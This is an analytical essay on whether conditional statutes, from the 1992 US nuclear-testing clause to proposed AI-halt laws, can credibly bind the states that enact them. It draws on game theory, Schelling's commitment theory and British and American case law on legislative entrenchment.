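# Do conditional domestic laws bind the states that pass them?

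## What is a conditional domestic law, and when does it count as a commitment?

A conditional domestic law is a statute that restrains its own state depending on what other states do. The United States has had one since 1992. It provides that "no underground test of nuclear weapons may be conducted by the United States" after 30 September 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Congress promised that the United States would not test unless another state did, but it did so in a domestic statute that no foreign government signed.

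Congress wrote that sentence and can delete it. A foreign government therefore has to decide whether the sentence is a commitment that will hold when it becomes inconvenient, or a statement of what one Congress intended, which the next majority can cancel. Proposals for an AI halt, meaning a legal stop on developing AI beyond a stated level of capability or computing power, raise the same doubt.

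### Start conditions and lapse conditions

The other side's conduct can enter a statute in two ways. A start condition brings the restraint into force only once other states act. A lapse condition ends a restraint already in force if another state does a named thing. The 1992 clause has a lapse condition. Applied to AI, the two might look like this (both clauses are invented):

- Start condition: "No person may train an AI system above the stated computing threshold, beginning on the day the President certifies that China is enforcing the same prohibition."
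- Lapse condition: "No person may train an AI system above the stated computing threshold after 1 January 2028. If anyone in another state trains such a system after that date, this prohibition ends."

Under the start clause, developers carry on as before and the country gives up nothing until its rival has acted. This clause also requires certification, a formal finding, usually by the executive, on whether other states have met the condition. Under the lapse clause, the country stops first and bears the losses from the first day, but in return others can see that it has stopped.

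A restraint that begins only when a condition is met may never begin. For example, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would outlaw all nuclear explosions, takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. According to the Congressional Research Service, 178 states had ratified it by December 2025, but these included only 35 of the 44, so the treaty was still not in force almost thirty years after it opened for signature.

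A lapse condition has the opposite weakness, since the restraint may end because of an event that has little to do with the rival the legislature had in mind. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since 1996, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that North Korea's six tests alone would allow the United States to resume testing. The effect of such tests depends on whose tests the law counts. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*, a summary of the Senate vote of August 1992, described the trigger as a test by the Commonwealth of Independent States, the grouping of former Soviet republics, so under that wording a North Korean test would not have ended the restraint.

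A state breaks no promise if it resumes the restricted activity because the law's lapse condition has been met, or if it never stops because the start condition was never met. The question of whether a conditional law commits the state that passed it arises only when the other side has done its part and the state no longer wants to comply.

### Treaties, pledges and plain bans

People sometimes confuse conditional laws with treaties, and nuclear testing provides an example of each. Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States owes the other parties an obligation not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. No foreign government is a party to the 1992 clause, and Congress can amend it without consulting one.

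An executive pledge does not require legislation. The condition in the 1992 clause was met long ago, and American underground testing has not resumed because successive presidents have chosen to continue a moratorium, most recently in the nuclear posture reviews of 2018 and 2022. A president can drop that policy without a vote. In October and November 2025 President Trump suggested that testing might restart, and in mid-December the Congressional Research Service still could not tell what policy change, if any, would follow.

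An unconditional ban holds whatever other states do. One is next to the 1992 clause in the United States Code. Its current text, as reproduced in *Testing of nuclear weapons* on the legal database Counsel Stack, forbids spending on the capability to test in the atmosphere and makes no exception for a foreign test. According to the Congressional Record, the underground ban was also unconditional in the version Senator Mark Hatfield first submitted, which ended with the date and had no "unless" clause.

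A conditional law depends on what others do, as a treaty does, but has the legal form of an unconditional ban. That form is a reason to think it is worth more than a president's word, since undoing a statute ordinarily takes another statute, but how much more is an open question.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making or breaking it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". Cheap talk can still be informative, because people act on what they hear, and a speaker whose interests overlap with the listener's has reason to want the listener's beliefs to be accurate.

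Their example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, which does not. Rayco has one demanding job and one undemanding job. Suppose Sally's payoff is 2 from the demanding job if her ability is high, 1 from the undemanding job if it is low, and 0 from a mismatch. Then she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if a low-ability Sally also gets 2 from the demanding job, perhaps because it pays better, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim.

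Most real situations fall between identical and directly opposed interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models these cases with a sender who knows a quantity on a scale and, in equilibrium, reports only the range in which it lies. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more informative the report can be. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything when interests are identical, but talk conveys no information when one side's gain is the other's loss.

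A halt statute might be worth passing even if the state that passed it could break it without penalty. If two governments each fear an uncontrollable AI system more than they fear falling behind, but neither is sure that the other feels the same, each can learn something from a vote in the other's legislature.

Promises about future conduct are harder to believe than reports about present facts. Farrell and Rabin use two tests to judge such promises. A promise is self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only if it were true. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. A promise that passes both tests is highly credible.

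In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate gives the other player no reason to believe it. In Farrell and Rabin's version, Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort in a joint enterprise. If both work hard, each gets 7. If both slack, each gets 6. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the worker 5. Susan's promise to work hard doesn't reveal her plans, because she wants Roberto to work hard whatever she intends to do. And if he believes her and works hard, she still does better by slacking, 8 against 7. Both therefore slack and get 6 each, whether or not she makes the promise.

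Two states are in Susan and Roberto's position if each would like the other to stop while it carries on. AI rivals may or may not be in that position. Farrell and Rabin also discuss the stag hunt, in which each hunter gets 9 if both hunt the stag, and a hunter who catches rabbits while the other waits for the stag gets 8. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt it too prefers to keep the promise. Yet a hunter who plans to break the promise would still like the other to believe it, since rabbits are easier to catch without competition. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talking doesn't help the hunters cooperate, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it helps a good deal. They also note experiments in which people facing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if it were a stag hunt, cooperating if they expect the other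 to. The stakes between nuclear or AI powers are not moderate, so that finding is only limited reassurance.

### Why a sincere promise can still fail

A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect its maker to keep, because breaking it would leave the maker worse off than keeping it. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed why sincerity is not enough to make a promise credible. The best plan today may include an action that will no longer be best when the time comes to take it, a problem economists now call time inconsistency.

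In Kydland and Prescott's simplest case, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain. The government could announce that it will never pay for dams and levees to protect anyone who does. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice. People expect this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. The same problem arises with patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expect that policy have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers are neither stupid nor evil. They do what is best at each date, and end up worse off than if they had been unable to choose.

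Suppose a legislature promises to halt AI development for as long as its rival does, and the rival stops. The rival's research teams disperse, and any lead it had shrinks. The legislature may then have more to gain from resuming than it ever did before, because the promise persuaded the rival to stop. A rival that foresees this will not stop in the first place, so the arrangement can fail even if neither side's preferences change. Elections add a separate difficulty, since the majority in office when resuming becomes tempting may never have liked the law.

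Kydland and Prescott's remedy is to govern by rules. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe one course in all circumstances, such as no flood relief ever, from rules that prescribe in advance different responses to different circumstances. A conditional law is the second kind. Writing a rule down does not give a later government a reason to follow it, so Kydland and Prescott suggested institutional arrangements that would make rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, such as a two-year delay before a new monetary or fiscal rule takes effect. They also wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice a departure.

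### The exit-cost test

A conditional law binds the government that passed it to the extent that exit cost exceeds temptation while the other side complies. Exit cost is everything the government would lose by repealing, suspending or evading the law, and temptation is what it would gain by abandoning its restraint.

Susan's temptation is 1, because she gets 8 by slacking while Roberto works and 7 if they both work. Suppose a law takes 2 from her payoff if she slacks while Roberto is working. Slacking then brings her 6, which is less than 7, so her promise to work becomes self-committing. The penalty has to be conditional, or Roberto could exploit her. If she lost 2 for slacking whatever he did, she would get 4 by slacking beside an idle Roberto and 5 by working, so she would go on working alone. If both are under the conditional penalty, neither gains by being the first to slack once both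 are working hard. Both slacking is still an equilibrium too, so a matching pair of laws can make mutual restraint stable but can't guarantee that the two sides reach it.

The calculation should exclude the effort of passing the law, which is already spent and which its author cannot recover by keeping the law. That effort may show that the author cared at the time, but it does not bind a later government. The calculation should also exclude losses that would follow without the law. If the rival would respond to any resumption by resuming too, the period of advantage is shorter and the temptation to resume is weaker, whether or not there is a law.

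Three things can still make a conditional law hard to repeal. The first is legislative effort, because the government has to find the time and the votes and win over every veto player, meaning every person or body that must agree to a change in the law. The second is public punishment, which political scientists call an audience cost when a leader is punished at home for going back on a public commitment. The third is entrenchment, which is anything legal or political that makes a law harder to change than an ordinary statute. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay would be a mild form of entrenchment.

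Together, these sources constrain a government only if it cannot get around them. The Congressional Research Service cites an Energy Department plan under which a president could declare a national emergency and waive the statutory and regulatory restrictions that slow a return to nuclear testing. Where such a route exists, a law may be easy to escape even if it is very hard to repeal, so the strength of the commitment depends on how difficult the easiest way out is.

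Voters at home can punish a government that abandons its pledge, and that punishment is part of what the government would lose by repealing the law. Governments abroad have to estimate the total loss, and how tempting repeal would be, before deciding whether to stop their own programmes. They may overestimate or underestimate how binding the law is. Even if the law does bind the state that passed it, a rival that thinks it could easily be repealed won't stop its own programme in response.

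The AI debate has made this a practical question because many who want a halt do not want their own country to halt alone. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour call for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains. They recommend international agreements that take effect only when a critical mass of countries has joined, so that "no country leaves itself stranded". A legislature can put the same kind of start condition into a domestic statute without waiting for a treaty. Its members can then vote for a halt that has almost no immediate effect on their country, which makes the bill easier to pass but also makes the vote weak evidence of what they would do later. If every country passes such a law and waits, nobody stops. If a rival does stop, the legislature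 must choose for the first time between following the law and continuing while the rival has stopped, and it could repeal the law with an ordinary bill.

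## How can a promise that depends on the other side bind the one who makes it?

A state that has promised to halt if its rival halts must still decide whether to keep its word once the rival has done so. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard account of how to settle such a decision in advance. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school. He then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations for the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe.

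### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956) argues in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain by giving up the ability to back down. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he just says he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

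The size of the forfeit matters. If it were $3,000, the buyer would still pay up to $17,000, and the seller could hold out for that. It also matters who takes the other side of the bet, because the seller could offer that person a modest sum to release the buyer. Schelling notes that betting with several people would make this harder, since the seller would have to bring all of them into the negotiation. A legislature that relies on an ordinary statute has a weaker commitment than the buyer, because it can release itself.

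Schelling's closest example to a conditional law is an American executive that negotiates with foreign governments under limits set by statute. If Congress will clearly not reconvene in time to change the law, the foreign governments can see that the executive cannot give way. An AI halt would have to last for years, and Congress, which meets every year, could change the law during that time. A halt statute could therefore bind the president in the way Schelling describes, but not Congress.

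### Threats and promises

Schelling's ideas became influential mainly as a theory of threats. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces their appeal to the years after 1945, when the United States had taken on security commitments around the world and needed others to believe it would fight to honor them. A halt law is mostly a promise, which works differently from a threat.

In a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as a party's statement that, if the other side acts in a certain way, it will do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If the party would want to do it anyway, he suggests calling the statement a warning. A warning only has to reach the other side, while a threat needs something that would make its author carry it out. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can hold the promiser to it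 or release him from it. Schelling says that bargainers need a promise whenever their agreement "leaves any incentive to cheat".

A conditional halt law contains both a warning and a promise. "If you race, we will race" is a warning when it comes from a state that would hate to halt alone, so the rival will believe it without further proof. "If you halt, we will halt" is a promise, and the state may have to give up a large gain to keep it. The 1992 nuclear testing clause specifies what ends the American restraint, but it sets no penalty for resuming tests while every other country refrains.

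Being open to a penalty can help a party make promises that others will rely on. Schelling points out that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It looks like a burden once a lawsuit arrives, but without it nobody would lend a corporation money or sign a contract with it. A domestic statute ordinarily gives a foreign government no comparable right to sue, so the penalty for breaking a conditional law has to come from somewhere else.

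Enforcing a promise also requires being able to tell whether it has been kept. Schelling advises writing the bargain in terms of something observable, even if the parties care about something else. For example, someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot may have to make payment depend on the candidate winning. Similarly, a government that fears dangerous AI capabilities might have to base its law on computing power, which inspectors have a better chance of measuring.

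### Ways of raising the cost of a breach

Schelling describes several ways to make a commitment hold, some of which a legislature can use better than others. The most secure is to remove the option. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy whatever makes the island useful. The AI equivalent would be to dismantle computing facilities, which a later government could rebuild only with time and money. If a statute only forbids their use, the facilities remain ready to use once it is repealed.

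A government can also hand the decision to someone with different incentives. In Schelling's example, a motor insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. An independent regulator might keep enforcing a halt after ministers had lost interest, but only while the legislature left its powers unchanged.

Sometimes a state can bind itself only by pledging its reputation. Both the promise and what the state then does have to be public. The pledge works best for a state that expects to make many more agreements, because breaking this one would make those harder to get. A government convinced that it won't need agreements once it wins the AI race would have little reason to worry about its reputation.

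Schelling also discusses hostages. He imagines every American five-year-old attending kindergarten in Russia, to assure the Soviet government that the United States would never launch a surprise attack. He cautions, however, that neither side can be sure how much the other values its hostages. Any penalty for breaking a halt law has the same problem, because the rival has to judge from outside how much the penalty would hurt.

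### A worked example

To see how large the penalty must be, suppose that states A and B each choose whether to halt or race. The table uses invented numbers and lists A's payoff first.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A has passed a law that requires it to halt if B halts. If B races, this start condition is not met, so the law never takes effect and each state gets 1. If B halts, A can keep its law and get 3, or abandon it and get 4 minus its exit cost. A therefore keeps the law only if its exit cost is at least 1. At exactly 1, A is indifferent, and the example assumes that it keeps the law. Schelling reaches the same result with a different matrix, in which a penalty works only if it exceeds 2. Any smaller penalty would just be a loss that the player imposes on himself.

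B has to act before it knows what A will do. Halting gets B 3 if A keeps the law and 0 if A does not, so if B thinks A will keep the law with probability *p*, halting is worth 3*p* to B on average. Racing is worth 1, so B halts only if *p* is above 1/3.

In general, the exit cost A needs is its payoff from racing alone minus its payoff when both halt. The probability B needs is a fraction. The top is B's payoff when both race minus its payoff from halting alone, and the bottom is its payoff when both halt minus its payoff from halting alone. Changing one payoff at a time gives these results:

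| Stakes | Exit cost A needs | Probability B needs |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | above 1/3 |
| Racing alone pays 8 | 5 | above 1/3 |
| Halting alone pays −10 | 1 | above 11/13, about 85% |
| Racing alone pays 2 | none | above 1/3 |

When racing alone has a payoff of 8, a law that was strong enough before no longer works unless the penalty for repeal is five times as large. B still needs only a one-in-three chance that A will comply, but it has less reason to think the chance is that high.

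If the payoff from halting alone is −10, perhaps because B believes that a rival with superintelligence could dominate it, A's temptation is unchanged. An exit cost of 1 would still be enough to bind A, but B needs to be about 85% confident that A faces such a cost. Suppose B thinks A's exit cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 4. B then puts the chance that A will keep its law at 75%, which would easily have been enough under the original stakes but is too low here.

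In the last row, A fears its own product, so its payoff from racing alone is only 2. A would rather halt alongside B than race alone, so it needs no exit cost to keep its promise. B may not know this, so the law's purpose is to inform B of A's preferences. As in the stag hunt, though, a state that planned to cheat would also want B to believe it had these preferences.

In the table, B takes the risk because it halts first. Once A has halted too, B is in A's position and gains 1 by resuming. For the arrangement to last, either both states must lose something by leaving it, or both must fear winning.

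### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways a government can try to make others believe it. It can tie its hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties its leader would face later for backing down, or it can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although their ability to do so also raises the risk of war. The model is about how states communicate their interests in foreign policy and in crises, so the result does not carry over directly to mutual restraint. Fearon also treats it as a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in all real cases.

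What A has already spent on its law does not count towards its exit cost, but B might still be able to infer from it which kind of state A is. Suppose A could be either a fearful state, which gets 2 from racing alone, or an ambitious one, which gets 4 and has no exit cost. If A persuades B to halt, the fearful state halts too and its payoff rises from 1 to 3, while the ambitious state races alone and its payoff rises from 1 to 4. The ambitious state would therefore spend up to 3 to be believed, and the fearful state only up to 2. Any expense that is the same for both and large enough to deter the ambitious state would also deter the fearful one.

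B can learn from the loss only if it would be larger for a state that plans to race. A fearful state might lose 1 by closing its largest training facilities, since it has no plans for them, while an ambitious state might lose 4. If only the fearful state would then find closure worthwhile, B could conclude that a state that closed them was fearful. Closure also makes training slower and more expensive to resume, which reduces the temptation to break the promise. B learns much less from a start condition, because an ambitious state can enact one as easily as a fearful state.

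If repeal would lower the payoff of any government of A by at least 1, B doesn't need to know whether A is fearful or ambitious, because either type of government would keep the law. This is an important advantage of tying hands over sinking costs when the two sides know little about each other's motives.

### Small stages

Schelling's other device, dividing the exchange into small steps, reduces how much either side has to trust the other. Suppose two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first risks being cheated, so neither may be willing to start. If they divide the million into many small gifts and take turns, each can stop as soon as the other does, and neither risks more than one small payment.

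The halt can be divided in the same way, into ten stages that are each worth a tenth of the payoffs in the first table. In every stage B halts first and A responds, and if A breaks its promise, both race from the next stage on. Cheating in any stage gains A 0.1 but loses it 0.2 in each stage that remains, so A is tempted to cheat only in the last. An exit cost of 0.1 is enough to remove that temptation, whereas the undivided bargain needed an exit cost of 1. Without any exit cost, B would expect A to cheat in the last stage and would refuse to halt in it. A would then have nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth, and the same reasoning would rule out a halt in every earlier stage.

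B also needs less confidence that A will comply. If B halts and A cheats at the first opportunity, B gets nothing in the first stage and 0.9 over the other nine, only 0.1 less than if it had raced throughout. If A complies to the end, B gets 3. Halting is therefore worthwhile if B thinks the chance that A will comply is more than 1 in 21, which is just under 5%.

Splitting the bargain into small stages works only if the benefits of cheating can be split too. If racing alone for one stage gave a state only a tenth of the full advantage, its rival could respond before much harm was done. But if a few months of secret development could produce a decisive lead, the first stage would be as dangerous as the whole bargain. Anyone who believes AI progress could become very fast should therefore expect less from small stages than someone who expects it to stay gradual.

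### Two laws that each depend on the other

If B also passes a conditional law, the two laws can fail to take effect even though both states want to comply. Suppose A's statute reads, "This prohibition is in force on any day on which State B's prohibition is in force," and B's is the same with the names swapped.

Both laws are followed to the letter if both prohibitions are in force, because both conditions are met, but also if neither is in force, because neither condition is met. The text rules out only the cases in which one prohibition is in force without the other. Since neither prohibition is in force on the day the laws pass, officials in each country could go on waiting for the other. Each state would then get 1 when it could have had 3, although neither wanted to cheat. A law that starts when the president certifies that China is enforcing the same prohibition has this defect if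 China's law contains a mirror-image clause.

One way out is to make the condition depend on what the other legislature has enacted. Whether a bill has become law is a fact that officials can establish without first deciding whether the law is in operation. The following wording (again invented) does this:

> "This prohibition takes effect on the thirtieth day after both this Act and a matching Act of State B have become law. An Act of State B matches if it prohibits the same training and takes effect on the same day as this Act. It may match although it is not yet in force."

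The clause on ending the restraint needs the same care. If each law remained in force only while the other did, a court that suspended one for a week would stop both, and neither could take effect again until the other did. It is safer for each law to lapse only if the other state does something specific, such as training a system above the threshold, and to include a way of restoring the prohibition once that state stops.

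### The conditional commitment mechanism

It is harder to say which laws should take effect when there are more than two countries and their promises differ in size. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose a general rule, the Conditional Commitment Mechanism, in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*. They designed it for emissions cuts, inspired by the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, a conditional agreement among American states about presidential elections.

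Each country publishes a function that specifies the least it will do in return for each combination of actions by the others. The function must never fall as the others do more. A combination of actions is feasible if no country has to do more than its own function offers, given what the others are doing. That is, *a*ᵢ ≤ *c*ᵢ(*a*₋ᵢ) for every country *i*, where *a*ᵢ is the country's action, *a*₋ᵢ is the others' actions, and *c*ᵢ is the country's function. The mechanism then selects the largest feasible combination, and every country must do at least its part. Heitzig proved in earlier work that there is always exactly one largest feasible combination.

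In the case of A and B, 1 stands for halting and 0 for racing. Each state offers 1 if the other halts and 0 otherwise. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both feasible, but (1, 0) is not, because A offers only 0 while B races. The largest feasible combination is (1, 1), so the rule gives "both in force" and removes the ambiguity.

Heitzig and colleagues suggest that countries could adopt the mechanism through ordinary domestic bills. In their example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne (a billion tonnes) of carbon for every two cut worldwide, up to ten a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut eight if the world total is at least thirty. Once all four bills have passed, cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 satisfy every condition and become binding at once, without a treaty or another vote. A halt bill could do the same by adding one sentence: "If this Act and the matching Acts of other states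 can all be in force consistently with their conditions, they are all in force."

In theory, if countries' preferences meet certain conditions and their commitments are binding, the stable outcomes of the commitment game are those that no group of countries could improve on by acting together. No change from any of these outcomes could help one country without hurting another.

The simulations are weaker evidence. Heitzig and colleagues had computer agents learn by trial and error in a simple game about cutting emissions. In a version with two countries, each would cut by 30% on its own, while cuts of 60% would be best for the pair. In the simple game, the agents did significantly better with the mechanism than without negotiation. But they did not reach the theory's stable outcomes, and sometimes they cut emissions by more than was worthwhile. The researchers suspect the cause was the learning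 algorithm, which the organisers of a competition had prescribed. Their results in a fuller model of the climate and the economy were mixed, and they chose not to rely on those results. Economists have also run experiments on conditional pledges with human subjects.

All the simulations assumed full compliance, which in the worked example means that every country's exit cost was higher than any temptation it could face. The mechanism therefore lets two willing states get started when they otherwise could not, but it leaves open whether a state will stay committed once its rival has stopped. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that if the bills are only weakly binding, countries would need monitoring and sanctions, as with a treaty. They add that citizens or campaign groups in many countries could ask the highest court to enforce the law.

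They also see an advantage in letting a country change its function on its own, for instance in a recession, with everyone else's obligations adjusting automatically. A small change in one country's offer to cut emissions may lead to small changes elsewhere, but a halt is closer to all or nothing. If one state could withdraw its offer by amendment, it would release the others too, without breaking any rule of the mechanism.

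### Does a legislature bind itself?

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to untie him. Many writers have described constitutions as a similar way for a people to protect itself against its own future mistakes. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who compared Ulysses' crew to ministers who refuse a king's commands when they break his own permanent decrees.

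Elster once came close to accepting this view, but he now objects that a legislature or constitutional assembly usually binds other people. Ulysses was the same person, with the same long-term interests, when he gave the order and when he was tied to the mast, whereas the majority that passes a law may share neither members nor aims with the majority that later wants to repeal it. Elster credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. He also objects that constitutions may not bind anyone, because a society has almost nothing outside itself that could hold it to its constitution. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis on the subject, calls these the "binding-others" and "non-bindingness" problems.

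The worked example can test the first of them. Suppose A's present majority would lose 2 by repealing the law, because its own voters support the halt and would punish a reversal. An opposition that has campaigned against the law would lose only 0.5. The temptation is 1 for both. The present majority would keep the law, since repeal would leave it with 2 instead of 3. The opposition would repeal it and get 3.5 instead of 3. If B thinks there is a 60% chance that the present majority will still be in office when the choice arises, B halts under the original stakes, because it needs only a one-in-three chance. If halting alone gives B −10, it needs about an 85% chance and keeps racing.

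Elster's objection therefore does not make commitment impossible, because the arithmetic holds even if one person makes the promise and another keeps it. Some of Schelling's own devices depend on separating the two, as when Congress limits what the president can concede. But the objection does change who must face the penalty for withdrawing. A penalty that would fall only on the legislators who passed the law is useless once they have lost office, while one that would fall on any government, such as a long legal delay before resuming, still applies after an election.

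A majority that expects to lose the next election might pass a halt law mainly to make life difficult for its successors, so its support for the law would give B little evidence of what they would do. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) separates strategic from nonstrategic precommitment. Ulysses' precommitment was nonstrategic, because the Sirens would have sung whether or not he was tied up. A halt law is strategic because it is meant to change B's behaviour, so it has to convince an outsider who can't see how firmly it binds.

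Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The crew had clear instructions to trust the one who spoke first, but B has none, and A's later government will have as good a claim to speak for the country as the one that passed the law. B has to estimate who will be in A's office when racing alone becomes attractive, and what they would lose by repealing the law.

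## Can a legislature legally stop its successors from repealing a law?

B would have far less to guess about if A's legislature could forbid later ones to repeal the halt. In Britain and the United States, an ordinary statute can't do that. At most, it can usually force a later majority to repeal the law openly or to compensate someone for the repeal. Constitutions and international law constrain later legislatures more, but a determined government can get out of those commitments too.

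### The British rule

British courts worked out the rule in two slum-clearance cases. An Act of 1919 fixed the compensation for owners whose land was taken by a public body, and provided that inconsistent provisions "shall cease to have or shall not have effect". The Housing Act 1925 then set different terms for slum property, and owners argued that the 1919 terms still applied. In *Vauxhall Estates* (1932), Mr Justice Avory answered that no Act can effectively stop a future Act from interfering with its provisions. The Court of Appeal agreed in *Ellen Street Estates* (1934), where Lord Justice Maugham added that Parliament cannot even bind itself to a particular form for later legislation. If two Acts are inconsistent, the later one repeals the earlier by implication.

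Lord Justice Laws discussed both cases in the Divisional Court's *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (decided 2002, reported 2003) and proposed an exception. An inspector had obliterated the official stamps on Mr Thoburn's weighing machines because the machines used imperial measures. The metric rules rested on a power in the European Communities Act 1972, and Thoburn's lawyer argued that a 1985 Act allowing both systems had impliedly repealed part of that power. Lord Justice Laws disagreed, saying that Parliament can repeal an ordinary statute by implication but needs clear words to repeal a "constitutional" one. Digestible Notes' *Implied Repeal and Constitutional Statutes* quotes his definition of a constitutional statute as one that shapes the relationship between citizen and state in some general way, or that changes the scope of fundamental rights. A law halting the training of large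 AI models would regulate an industry, so it would probably not qualify.

Lord Justice Laws did not need the exception to decide the case, but *Constitutional Statutes*, a paper on the origins of the idea, argues that judges, legislators and the executive have since accepted it. The exception still offers little protection against a majority willing to repeal a law expressly, as Parliament did with the 1972 Act in 2018. In 2023 opponents of the post-Brexit trade rules for Northern Ireland told the UK Supreme Court that only express words could override the Acts of Union. The court rejected the argument, Green (2023) reports, because a later Act required courts to read every other enactment subject to the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the judges found that clear enough.

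A different way to protect a law is to change the procedure for repealing it, which lawyers call a manner-and-form requirement. Whether such a requirement can bind later Parliaments came up indirectly in the House of Lords' *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), in which supporters of fox-hunting challenged the Hunting Act 2004. The Commons had passed the Act without the upper house's consent, under Acts of 1911 and 1949 that allow this. The challenge failed, but if Parliament can make some laws easier to pass, perhaps it can make others harder. Three judges addressed this in remarks that did not decide the case. Lord Steyn said that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority for a specific purpose, and that nobody could then disregard the requirement. Lady Hale thought that the same might be true of a referendum. Lord Hope kept to the older view that Parliament cannot entrench an Act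 at all.

A referendum requirement did hold in Australia. In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales provided that nobody could abolish its upper house, or repeal the provision itself, without the voters' approval. A new majority tried to do both without a referendum. The High Court of Australia (1931) ruled, with two judges dissenting, that it could not, because a British statute of 1865 required colonial legislatures to follow whatever manner and form the law laid down. This reasoning does not extend to the British Parliament, which has no legislature above it.

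In the European Union Act 2011, the UK Parliament required a referendum before ministers could approve various treaty changes that gave the EU more power. No referendum took place under the Act, and Parliament repealed it through the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, by ordinary majority and without a referendum on the repeal. By then voters had chosen to leave the EU, so the requirement no longer served a purpose. The repeal doesn't settle whether Steyn and Hale were right, because the 2011 Act never required a referendum for its own repeal. A halt law that set no special requirement for its own repeal would be as easy to remove as any other statute, even if it made individual training runs hard to approve.

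### The American rule

American courts reached a similar position. Ohio's legislature had "permanently established" a county seat in Canfield, and a later legislature moved it. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that every legislature has the same power to repeal laws as its predecessors had to enact them. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) reports a consensus among constitutional theorists that Congress could ignore a statute requiring a two-thirds vote for its own repeal. It adds that the rule is largely untested because legislatures seldom try to break it.

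Repealing a law does not always undo what people acquired under it. In 1795 Georgia's legislature, many of whose members had taken bribes, sold a vast area of land to speculators, and the next legislature annulled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice Marshall accepted that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature". But he refused to let Georgia take the land back from later buyers who had done nothing wrong, because the sale was a contract and the Constitution forbids the states to impair contracts.

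That clause does not apply to Congress, but the federal government can still owe money when it breaks an agreement. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment that helped them meet capital requirements. Congress abolished the treatment in 1989, and three institutions sued. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages. Under the leading opinion, the contracts were promises to bear the cost if the law changed, so Congress had remained free to change it. An ordinary halt statute does not give anyone such a contract.

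American courts would also let Congress override a halt written into a treaty. In 1888 Congress passed a statute that conflicted with US treaties with China. It barred Chinese labourers from returning to the United States, even those who held certificates of re-entry. The Supreme Court upheld the statute the next year in *Chae Chan Ping v. United States*, on the principle that the most recent expression of the sovereign's will controls. The treaty still binds the state internationally, so the state is in breach towards its treaty partner even though its own courts apply the new statute.

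### Should legislatures be able to bind their successors?

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that the American rule is a mistake and that Congress should be free to entrench ordinary statutes. They imagine a law that bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later simple majority could repeal the two-thirds rule first and then the ban, unless the rule also applies to its own repeal, a safeguard that Britain's referendum locks lacked. A hostile majority might also leave the ban in place and order the park police to ignore cyclists. Posner and Vermeule reply that courts deal with evasion of every kind of law, including constitutions, and that nobody concludes from this that constitutions are impossible.

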